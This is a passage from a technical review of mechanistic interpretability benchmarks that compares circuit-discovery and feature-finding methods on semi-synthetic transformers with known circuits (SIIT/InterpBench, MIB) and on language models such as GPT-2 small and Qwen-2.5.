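The main evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr-based models. Gupta and colleagues trained each until it scored 100% on held-out inputs on two measures: interchange intervention accuracy, and a strict version that counts how often the output stays the same after a swap outside the circuit. Most models took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor, but Mueller and colleagues needed 70 hours on a more powerful processor for an IOI model of the same size. Not every program yields a usable model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied SIIT to 30 more programs from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection and kept only the 8 that passed its reconstruction check.

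The strictness loss mostly kept components outside the circuit from affecting the output. In 12 of the 16 models, swapping an outside component changed practically none of the outputs. The largest effect was in the model for `frac_prevs`, where swapping one outside component changed 9% of them. Models trained with IIT alone often had outside components with large effects. Swapping a component inside the circuit usually changed every output.

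By the same measure, the boundary between circuit and non-circuit components is far less sharp in GPT-2 small than in the semi-synthetic models. When Gupta and colleagues swapped single components on 10,000 IOI sentences, swapping one in the hand-found circuit changed 2.8% of the outputs on average, and swapping one outside it changed 0.9%. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. (The comparison leaves out the first MLP layer, which changed 99.9% of outputs but which Wang and colleagues had not studied.)

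### How realistic the models are

Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their models resemble naturally trained ones. First, they compared histograms of the weights in one MLP matrix across models for `frac_prevs`. Second, they ran ACDC on several kinds of model at many thresholds, mean-ablated everything it excluded from the circuit, and measured each model's remaining accuracy. The correlation between two models' results is high if they lose accuracy at similar thresholds.

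| Type of model | Difference from natural weights (KL divergence, lower is closer) | Correlation with natural model after ACDC's pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The correlations are averages over five tasks. On both measures, SIIT models are much closer than Tracr models to naturally trained ones.

The last row shows that these proxies prove little. IIT models look at least as natural as SIIT models, although their circuits leak. Gupta and colleagues reasonably consider the differences too small to support any substantial claim, but this also means we cannot use either measure to distinguish a model with the right circuit from one with a wrong circuit. A histogram ignores where the weights are, so shuffling all the entries of a matrix would leave its histogram unchanged but almost certainly ruin the network.

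These comparisons have two further limits. The researchers trained special models for them, the same size as the Tracr ones, so the spare heads of the benchmark models played little or no part. The "natural" models were also small transformers trained on the same single task. The evidence therefore supports the claim that SIIT removes Tracr's most obvious peculiarities, but it does not show that a semi-synthetic model organises its computation as a language model would.

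Using SIIT models instead of Tracr models should make the test harder, because a method can no longer score well just by detecting which weights are zero. It did for ACDC, whose edge AUROC was at least as high on the Tracr model as on the SIIT model in all but 5 cases.

### Which methods find the circuits

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five circuit discovery methods. ACDC ablates edges one at a time, while EAP estimates the effects of all edges from a single gradient per input. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over ten points. Standard Subnetwork Probing (node SP) selects components, and a variant (edge SP) selects edges.

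The results, based on edge AUROC, were:

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Edge SP | 0.03 | 0.54 |

The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. ACDC clearly did better than EAP and node SP. The advantage over node SP is a new finding, since Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison, on a handful of tasks, had not shown which of the two was better.

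The lower half of the table is less clear. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, ACDC differs significantly from edge SP but not from EAP-IG, even though the effect size is slightly larger for EAP-IG. Both effect sizes are close to what chance would give. Gupta and colleagues made ten pairwise comparisons, and the standard correction for that many would lower the cutoff to 0.005, which the edge SP result does not meet. They conclude that EAP-IG is "as good as ACDC" on these tasks, but failing to find a difference in 16 models doesn't establish that there is none.

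(The paper names the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. Its p-value for node SP is what a paired test on 16 cases can give, while an unpaired test with an effect size of 0.74 would give about 0.02. A paired test is the better choice anyway, because every method ran on the same models.)

The comparison puts node SP at a built-in disadvantage. Node SP picks components, and the researchers counted an edge as found if node SP had picked the components at both ends. If a circuit contains two components that aren't directly connected, node SP cannot leave out the edge between them.

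Many of the circuits also seem to be very small. In 8 of the 16 models, the lowest and highest effects reported for the circuit's components are identical, which suggests that the circuit has only one component. This would fit their tasks. For example, a network needs only a lookup table in one MLP layer to label each word by whether its length is odd or even. On such models, a method only has to find the one component that matters and the few edges attached to it, whereas in the IOI circuit it would have to trace a computation through several steps. ACDC did worse than every method except EAP on the odd-or-even model, and nobody has explained why.

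A method can also do well without interventions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) records a model's activations on ordinary inputs and uses sparse linear regression to predict later components from earlier ones. It keeps an edge where the regression finds a strong dependence. On the same 16 cases and the IOI task, the resulting circuits differed from the true ones by about as many edges as EAP-IG's circuits did. Regression can mistake correlation for influence. The strictness loss may reduce this risk by training components outside the circuit not to pass on anything that varies with the input. If so, the method would work less well on a language model, which is not trained with that loss.

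### Small gradients

Gupta and colleagues inspected their models by hand and found very small gradients. They suggest that training to 100% on both measures may have caused this, and that the small gradients could explain the weak results of SP and EAP.

A simple calculation shows how perfect training could mislead EAP (the author's own arithmetic). Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the correct one has a logit g higher than the other. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and its slope is −1/(1 + eᵍ). If ablating an edge reverses the gap from g to −g in a straight line, the estimates of how much the loss rises are:

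| Gap before and after ablation | One gradient (EAP) | Ten gradients (EAP-IG) | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → −10 | 0.0009 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 → −1 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 |

A very confident model sits where the loss is almost flat, so one gradient there reveals next to nothing. Integrated gradients also sample the steep part of the curve. This agrees with the good results of EAP-IG. (It did not rescue the method in the earlier example of Tracr's attention, where the whole change falls between two sampling points.)

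However, shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not change an AUROC, which depends only on the order of the edges' scores. The order can change if gradients shrink more on some inputs than on others. The slope at a gap of 5 is nearly 150 times the slope at a gap of 10, so the few inputs on which the model is least certain may dominate EAP's average. It is not known whether this happened in the benchmark.

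Edge SP is harder to fit into this explanation, because it relies on gradients as much as node SP does yet came close to ACDC. The rule for converting components into edges could explain node SP's result on its own.

The explanation remains plausible for EAP. If it is correct, the poor score is partly an artefact of how the models were trained. A language model usually spreads its probability over many next tokens, so its loss is seldom this flat. Researchers could test the explanation directly by running EAP on the same models at an earlier stage of training, when they were accurate but less certain.

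### Whether the answer key is right

A semi-synthetic model is useful as a test subject only if it uses the circuit it was trained to follow. The strictness loss checks this with interchange interventions, so Gupta and colleagues also checked it with other kinds of ablation.

Mean ablation gave nearly the same result, with components outside the circuit having little or no effect. Under zero ablation, however, removing at least one outside component changed some of the outputs in 8 of the 16 models. The effect was largest in a model that computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. Zeroing changed at least 75% of the outputs for half of that model's outside components, and all of the outputs for one of them. In a model that detects spam by keywords, zeroing the circuit itself changed none of the outputs, while zeroing an outside component changed up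 to 10% of them.

Gupta and colleagues say that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers distrust zero ablation. Node C in the 3x + 2 example shows how both points can hold. C always outputs 2, so replacing its value with one from another input, or with the average, changes nothing, but replacing it with zero turns 3x + 2 into 3x. Whether C belongs to the circuit depends on whether a circuit should include constants. Most of the components outside the circuits with large zero-ablation effects had outputs that varied little from input to input, as this explanation predicts. A few did not fit, including the last MLP layer of a model that counts words by length, whose role the researchers say is not well understood.

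An ablation method can therefore look good on one kind of test model and bad on another. ACDC scored perfectly with zero ablation on Conmy and colleagues' compiled models. On the semi-synthetic models, zero ablation would cause a method to report components that are not part of the known circuit.

#### Ablating everything outside at once

Constants can't explain another of Gupta and colleagues' results. They mean-ablated all the outside components together, which is the usual test of faithfulness. If those components did nothing or contributed only constants, the models should have kept working. Some did:

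| Task | Accuracy with only the circuit left |
|---|---|
| Label each token's sentiment by its emojis | 100% |
| Detect spam | 100% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 83% |
| Return the input unchanged | 63% |
| Opening minus closing brackets | 53% |
| Fraction of "x" so far (`frac_prevs`) | 0% |

The last two rows use a strict criterion, which counts an answer as wrong if it shifts by 0.05 or more. For `frac_prevs`, 84% of the answers were within 0.25 of the original, but 0.25 is a large error for a number between 0 and 1.

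Part of the drop may come from small shifts that are harmless individually but add up. Ablating many components at once can also put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use, and Gupta and colleagues expect realistic models to have the same problem. Since even a known circuit can score badly on faithfulness, a low score for a proposed circuit in a language model doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong.

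#### Backups that single swaps miss

A more worrying possibility is that training taught the outside components to cover for one another. The original strictness loss swaps only one of them at a time. Suppose the 3x + 2 network has three copies of node B, each of which doubles A's output, and a later layer uses the median of the three (another of the author's own examples). For a base of 1 and a source of 4:

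| Nodes swapped | A | Copies of B | C | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| One copy of B | 1 | 8, 2, 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Two copies of B | 1 | 8, 8, 2 | 2 | 11 | 5 |

This network satisfies all three losses if training swaps only one outside node at a time, but the doubling still happens outside the circuit.

For the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues adopted a change proposed in a follow-up project because of this suspicion. Each training step now selects each outside component with 50% probability and swaps all the selected ones together. In the example, this would swap at least two copies of B half the time, so the doubling would no longer go undetected. The new procedure also adds the three losses together and makes one update per batch, because the old one kept moving the weights towards three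 different minima.

The 16 models in the method comparison predate this change. No experiment has shown that they contain backups, but backups would produce the low accuracies seen in the faithfulness test. Many of the later models have a different weakness, falling just short of 100% on the two intervention measures. The model that counts how often each token occurs, for instance, reached 99.92% inside the circuit and 99.62% outside it.

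Even perfect scores wouldn't fully determine how the network computes its output, because SIIT swaps whole heads and MLP layers. It doesn't constrain the query, key and value parts within a head, so Gupta and colleagues grade methods only at the level of heads. It also doesn't intervene on single edges, although the edge AUROC measures how accurately methods identify them. Two circuit components could therefore exchange a signal that the Tracr program doesn't use, as long as swapping whole components wouldn't reveal any effect of that signal on the output.

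### Several valid explanations for one network

A network trained to follow a program may have other valid explanations besides that program. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many explanations of a network can meet the field's usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible subnetwork.

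Researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates that fitted their activations, which could be done in 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. This gave 159 alignments with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

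Two algorithms can have the same outputs but different intermediate variables. For example, one program for XOR computes "p or q" and "p and q", and returns "true" if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "p and not q" and "q and not p", and returns "true" if either is true.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, counted as labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys and that the problem might not affect language models, but they argue that anyone who believes it doesn't should show why it would disappear. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

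An interchange intervention accuracy of 100% means that the chosen program is a valid description of a semi-synthetic model, but a different program could also score 100%. The strictness loss narrows down where the computation happens. Méloux and colleagues recommend criteria that require a causal reason for leaving a component out of an explanation, and the strictness loss trains the network so that such a reason exists. But the loss doesn't constrain what happens inside the components that remain.

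This matters little for circuit discovery, which only identifies components and edges, but more for methods used to explain what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) grades such explanations for 163 components of InterpBench models against answers derived from the original RASP programs. An agent's explanation could in principle pass every intervention test and still be marked wrong because it differs from the answer derived from the program.

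Having many networks that run the same algorithm is also useful for testing. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. Using a technique from Gupta and colleagues' work, they made 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights. They then tested a measure of whether networks run the same algorithm, which compares their internal representations and doesn't require identifying the algorithm. Networks built from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Researchers could not have calibrated the measure this way on language models, because nobody knows for certain which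 of them share an algorithm.

### Several circuits through one MLP

Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. They had expected this, since a network trained on more tasks has less unused capacity. Gupta and colleagues suggest that models with many circuits could make their benchmark more realistic.

In a first attempt, the follow-up project that proposed the new sampling used four small tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated tokens, and combined several of them in one transformer. A token at the start of each input specifies the task, and an otherwise unused attention head reads it. Each task has its own attention heads, but the circuits share the same MLP layers.

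The researchers wanted to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are common in language models. Superposition is one common explanation for such neurons, so these models could have been used to test sparse autoencoders against a known answer. The researchers released the models but ran out of time before checking whether any neurons had become polysemantic. SIIT's losses don't prevent two circuits that share an MLP layer from using separate neurons in it.

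Another difficulty for the project was that any future test would be hard to interpret. If a sparse autoencoder failed to find features that match the variables of the known circuits, the autoencoder might be at fault, or SIIT might not have made the network represent those variables as intended. To tell which, a researcher would need other evidence of how the network stores the variables. Semi-synthetic models, unlike compiled ones, don't provide that evidence.

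## Whether scores on known circuits predict results on trained language models

If known circuits are good tests, the methods that do best on them should also do best on language models. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, allows a direct comparison for circuit discovery. They graded ten methods on a semi-synthetic IOI model with a known circuit, then ran as many as was feasible on four language models (GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B). The language-model tasks were IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

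### Scoring circuits without an answer key

On the semi-synthetic model, the score is edge AUROC. On the language models, it is based on faithfulness. A circuit's faithfulness depends on how many edges it keeps, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They then reduce the resulting curve to two numbers. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges and f is its faithfulness,

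CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk
CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. In practice, the researchers join the measured points with straight lines and add up the areas.

Here is an example with fewer sizes (the numbers are the author's own):

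| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The four strips under the first curve have areas of 0.04, 0.11, 0.39 and 0.55, which add up to a CPR of 1.09. The strips for the distances add up to a CMD of 0.23.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer, like the two opposing heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. A circuit without them gives a larger logit difference than the full model. This improves the CPR score but counts as an error under CMD. CPR is therefore better for finding what helps a model do a task, while CMD is better for explaining everything the model does on it.

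Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with at most 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the range, yet Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has about 3%. Drawing straight lines between the measured circuit sizes also affects the scores, as the random baseline shows (the author's own arithmetic). Suppose a random ordering of the edges recovers nothing until every edge is included. Faithfulness is then 0 at 50% of the edges and 1 at 100%, and the straight line between those points gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. These are exactly MIB's scores for random orderings on GPT-2 small.

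### The rankings side by side

The ten methods are mostly relatives of ones described earlier:

- **Edge patching** ablates every edge separately and measures the exact effect.
- **EAP** estimates those effects from gradients. MIB includes versions with three replacement values: the value on another input, the mean, and an "optimal" value trained to do as little damage as possible.
- **EAP-IG** averages the gradients over several points, either between two inputs or between two sets of activations.
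- **Node attribution patching (NAP)** estimates effects for single dimensions of a component's output instead of for edges. NAP-IG adds integrated gradients.
- **Information flow routes (IFR)** uses no ablation. It keeps an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input.
- **Uniform gradient sampling (UGS)** learns which edges to keep, as Edge Pruning does.

These are the results for IOI, in order of the score on the known circuit:

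| Method | Known circuit, edge AUROC | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| EAP, optimal value | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| EAP, another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
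| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |

Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG with interpolated inputs as the best method overall on the language models. On the known circuit, it ties with IFR, a method that barely beats a random ordering on Qwen-2.5.

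A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. All ten methods ran on three combinations of language model and task. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the known-circuit scores and each set of language-model scores, with the sign arranged so that agreement is positive (the author's own arithmetic from MIB's rounded scores, leaving out the random baseline):

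| Language model and task | CMD, all ten methods | CMD, without edge patching | CPR, all ten methods | CPR, without edge patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | −0.03 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.55 | 0.44 | −0.23 | −0.14 |

With ten unrelated methods, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only one of the six correlations across all ten methods reaches that, and only barely. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because five of the ten methods are versions of EAP and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Scores on the known circuit separate good methods from bad ones to some extent, at least by CMD, but they are a poor guide to which method is best.

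When methods are ranked by CMD on IOI, the rankings for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 have a correlation of 0.47, or 0.89 without edge patching (also calculated for this report). With that one erratic method excluded, the two trained models' rankings are much more similar to each other than either is to the known circuit's ranking.

#### Why exact edge patching did so badly

Edge patching computes exactly what EAP estimates, but it did worse than a random ordering on the known circuit. A researcher who relied on that test would have rejected edge patching, even though it was the best method for IOI in GPT-2 small. The test would have been a useful warning for Qwen-2.5, where edge patching's CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.01 for the best method.

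Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for edge patching's score of 0.28 on the known circuit. The first is that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. This can't be the full explanation, because too little data should push a score towards 0.5, or chance, while 0.28 means that the method mostly ranked false edges above true ones. The second is that edge patching ablates each edge by itself, which may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. But EAP also treats each edge separately, and it scored 0.73 on the same circuit, so this can't account for the gap between the two methods. The low score may partly come from the signs of the effects. If a true edge has a strong negative effect, a ranking by signed effect puts it last, while a ranking by absolute size puts it near the top.

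#### Replacement values

EAP did slightly better on the known circuit with mean ablation (0.78) than with values from another input (0.73). But on the language models, values from another input gave a better CMD in all 11 combinations of model and task, often by a wide margin.

Mueller and colleagues expected the result on language models because their faithfulness test replaces activations with values from another input, which gives an advantage to methods that do the same when searching for a circuit. Grading with edge AUROC involves no ablation, so it gives no such advantage. The two tests may therefore disagree here even if EAP works equally well on both kinds of model.

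### How much one network can show

The known-circuit column comes from a single network with six layers and four heads per layer, trained on one simplified task. Random orderings should score 0.5 on average but got 0.44, so the differences among the top scores in the table, which range from 0.71 to 0.81, may mean little.

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs scored slightly below EAP on MIB's one network, but EAP-IG did better in larger samples. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reran older methods on 16 semi-synthetic models, and a version of EAP-IG averaged 0.949 against EAP's 0.896. EAP-IG also scored higher in Gupta and colleagues' comparison on 16 models.

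INTERPBENCH's 86 models contain far fewer than 86 distinct circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* excluded 48 of the models as duplicates because their circuits, once converted to the form used for grading, were the same as those of 8 others. Results from models that share a circuit are not independent evidence about a method.

Few known-circuit scores have been added to MIB's comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight circuit discovery methods. It gives CPR and CMD for the new methods on language models, but no scores on the known circuit.

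The entries did well on the language models. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs. Another team resampled the data many times and dropped edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign, which contributed to some of the best CMD scores.

A third team's method, Isolating Path Effects, scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On IOI, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. A method can therefore succeed on one language model and fail on another on the same task, so its score on a known circuit could not have predicted both results.

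### Recovering edges and preserving behaviour

In MIB, the network with the known circuit is a different kind of network from the language models and is scored differently. To separate the effects of these two differences, we need both kinds of score on the same networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* provides them for 16 semi-synthetic models, most of them from INTERPBENCH.

Its new method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains a neural network on models with known circuits, then uses that network to find circuits in other models. The researchers also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining networks that process graphs. It is fitted separately to each model and learns which edges preserve that model's output. The table gives averages over the 16 models. Average precision is high when a method ranks the true edges near the top.

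| Method | Average precision | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.054 | 0.945 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 | 0.956 |
| PGExplainer | 0.553 | 0.105 | 0.894 |
| Edge SP | 0.509 | 0.047 | 0.952 |
| GCL | 0.489 | 0.179 | 0.820 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.168 | 0.831 |
| GCL, ignoring connections between edges | 0.379 | 0.190 | 0.809 |
| Node SP | 0.352 | 0.138 | 0.861 |

The rank correlation between average precision and CMD is 0.71 (the author's own arithmetic), higher than any of the MIB figures. With only eight methods, this result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the idea that the disagreement in MIB comes partly from the change of network, not only from the change of score.

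The rest comes from differences in what the scores measure. Node SP has the worst average precision but a better CMD than GCL. This makes sense because SP learns to preserve a model's behaviour, while GCL learns to identify the true edges. A circuit can preserve the behaviour without containing the true edges, and some of Gupta and colleagues' known circuits scored badly for faithfulness despite containing every true edge.

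In every row of the table, CPR and CMD add up to 0.999, the width of the range of circuit sizes (0.001 to 1). That can only happen if faithfulness never rises above 1 (the author's own inference). In GPT-2 small, by contrast, edge patching found circuits with a CPR of 2.30. Either the semi-synthetic models contain no components that oppose the right answer, or the performance measure used for them could not score a circuit above the full model. In both cases CPR and CMD rank the methods identically, so these tests can't show how well a method deals with opposing components.

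### Methods that learn from constructed networks

ACDC follows the same procedure on any network, so a misleading test result can only lead a researcher to wrongly choose or reject it. Poor transfer is a more serious problem for a method trained on constructed networks, because the method can learn whatever those networks have in common, including their peculiarities.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to translate Tracr's compiled weights back into RASP code. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and gave the decompiler each weight matrix as one token. Its design follows Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, but it takes weights as input instead of audio and produces code instead of text.

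On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the decompiler's answers were identical to the original code and 73% gave the same outputs. Some of the differences were harmless. In one case, the answer used a different function from the original program, but the two functions agree on all non-negative numbers, and the variable was a count.

Matching outputs is still a weak test of whether a program explains how a network works. In a sample of 10,000 of these random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had the same code as another program. A decompiler could therefore return a program that matches the network's outputs but computes them differently.

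Thurnherr and Riesen evaluate their decompiler only on compiled models. They warn that Tracr's weights are mostly zeros in a regular arrangement, while trained weights are dense and unstructured. A decompiler that learned to rely on the zeros would not find them in a trained model. They suggest training on compressed Tracr models as a step towards realistic weights. Size is another obstacle, since their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it can decompile. Huang and colleagues' decompiler avoids the transfer problem because it rewrites the network it is given instead of learning from examples, and it works on small trained transformers.

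*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* starts from semi-synthetic models, which are closer to trained ones. Its method, GCL, represents a model as a graph and describes each edge using the model's activations and gradients. A graph neural network then estimates the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. The network passes information between connected edges, so its estimate for one edge can depend on the others. This could help when two edges matter only in combination, which scoring each edge separately cannot capture.

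The main difficulty was a shortage of examples. Only 8 of the 30 models the researchers tried to add were usable. Adding these to the INTERPBENCH models gave 25 cases for training and 16 for testing. The researchers avoided splitting related programs between the two sets.

On the 16 test cases, GCL's median edge AUROC was 0.946, which fell to 0.926 when the network could not pass information between edges. PGExplainer scored 0.950 without learning from known circuits, although the researchers used some to choose its settings. Training on known circuits therefore brought no clear advantage, and PGExplainer has the practical benefit of being fitted directly to a new model.

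The ranking of these methods depends on how the AUROC is calculated. The figures above use circuits of ten fixed sizes, as MIB does. If every possible cutoff is used instead, ACDC comes first with a median of 0.979, GCL gets 0.945, and PGExplainer drops to 0.887. The GCL figure is for the version that did best in training under this calculation.

A method can also have a high AUROC and still make many errors. In the median test case, only 5.7% of the edges belong to the circuit, so a method can rank most false edges low and still have several near the top. When GCL could return no more edges than the true circuit contains, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall was 0.462. ACDC did better on both, at 0.708 and 0.562.

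The researchers limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models. The largest test graph has 1,520 edges, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 small, and none of the semi-synthetic models has layer normalisation. GCL may also have learned to recognise effects of SIIT that ordinary training doesn't produce. A first test of this would be to run GCL on a language model and measure the faithfulness of the circuits it finds. The researchers propose such tests as future work.

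### Agents that explain components

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark for the step after circuit discovery. It consists of 84 INTERPBENCH circuits with 163 annotated components. An agent receives a circuit and a few example inputs and outputs, and has to explain what each component does and what task the model performs.

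The researchers chose constructed networks because an agent may remember published circuits instead of working them out, as Claude Opus 4.1 could with the IOI circuit. They left out INTERPBENCH's two IOI models for the same reason. An agent might still remember one of the tasks, `frac_prevs`, because it is the main example in the Tracr paper.

Their own agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, forms a hypothesis, and tests it by writing and running code for an intervention. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times in all. At the end, it describes each component and assigns it one of five tags, such as "aggregator" for a component that combines information from several positions.

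To test whether the results hold for a trained model, the researchers also ran HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. The circuit's ten components come from a paper that appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the models involved. The last column shows the author's own conversion of the Llama ratings to the benchmark's scale, where a correct description counts as 1 and a partly correct one as 0.5.

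| Language model running HyVE | Correct tags | Correct task descriptions | Component descriptions, benchmark | Llama components: correct, partly correct, wrong | Component descriptions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 0.58 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 0.59 | 1, 2, 7 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 0.46 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 0.25 | not tested | |

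Claude and GPT-5.4 did better on the Llama circuit than on the benchmark. But Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark by a small margin, got seven of ten components wrong in the Llama circuit.

The researchers attribute Gemini's errors to mistaking correlation for causation. Some of the Llama components look important under a "logit lens", which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output, but ablating them has little effect. The researchers kept these components in the test to see whether an agent would notice. In the benchmark, every component an agent sees belongs to a circuit that SIIT trained to affect the model's output, so an agent that assumes each component is important will rarely be wrong, and Gemini's weakness would hardly have shown up.

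This evidence comes from one circuit with ten components, and the graders were different. Three people rated the Llama descriptions by majority vote, while two language models rated the benchmark descriptions and the lower score counted. The stricter rule may explain why the benchmark scores are low. Gemini's drop is too large to attribute to the grading, since the grading changed in the same way for the other two models.

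Some of the benchmark's scores are also better measures of interpretability than others. The most common tag, "mapper", applies to 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. An agent can also sometimes infer the task from the example inputs and outputs alone. When the researchers gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, it described the task correctly as often as HyVE running on the same model (77%). But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network.

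The score for component descriptions is therefore the most relevant one for judging whether an agent understands a circuit, and it is the only score the researchers reported for Llama.

### Sparse autoencoders

Known-answer tests for sparse autoencoders involve features instead of circuits. A researcher chooses a set of directions, generates artificial activations by adding up a few of them at a time, and trains an autoencoder on those activations. The autoencoder passes if the directions it learns match the chosen ones. Sharkey and colleagues reported in 2022 that sparse autoencoders could recover known features from toy data of this kind.

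MIB includes a harder test on language models. In one task, the model answers questions about cities, and the researcher looks for the features that represent, say, a city's country. The researcher then tests these features with an interchange intervention, which replaces their values with those from another city. If the features are the right ones, this should change the model's answer about the country but not its answers about the continent or language.

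Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing a model's activations into features. They trained a mask to select the relevant features from a published sparse autoencoder, and did the same with plain neurons, by which they mean the individual dimensions of the activation vector. They also tried distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions specifically to make the interventions succeed. For Gemma-2, the percentages of correct answers, averaged over layers, were:

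| Features | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 |
| Plain neurons | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| Whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 |

The autoencoder's features did slightly worse than plain neurons here. Across all of MIB's tasks, the features averaged lower than the neurons in each of the 16 cases where both were tested (the author's own count), though sometimes by only a point or two.

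The outcomes differ partly because toy data fit the autoencoder's assumptions. Every artificial activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, which is the structure an autoencoder is designed to find. Language models may store some of their information differently, and the toy data would not reveal that.

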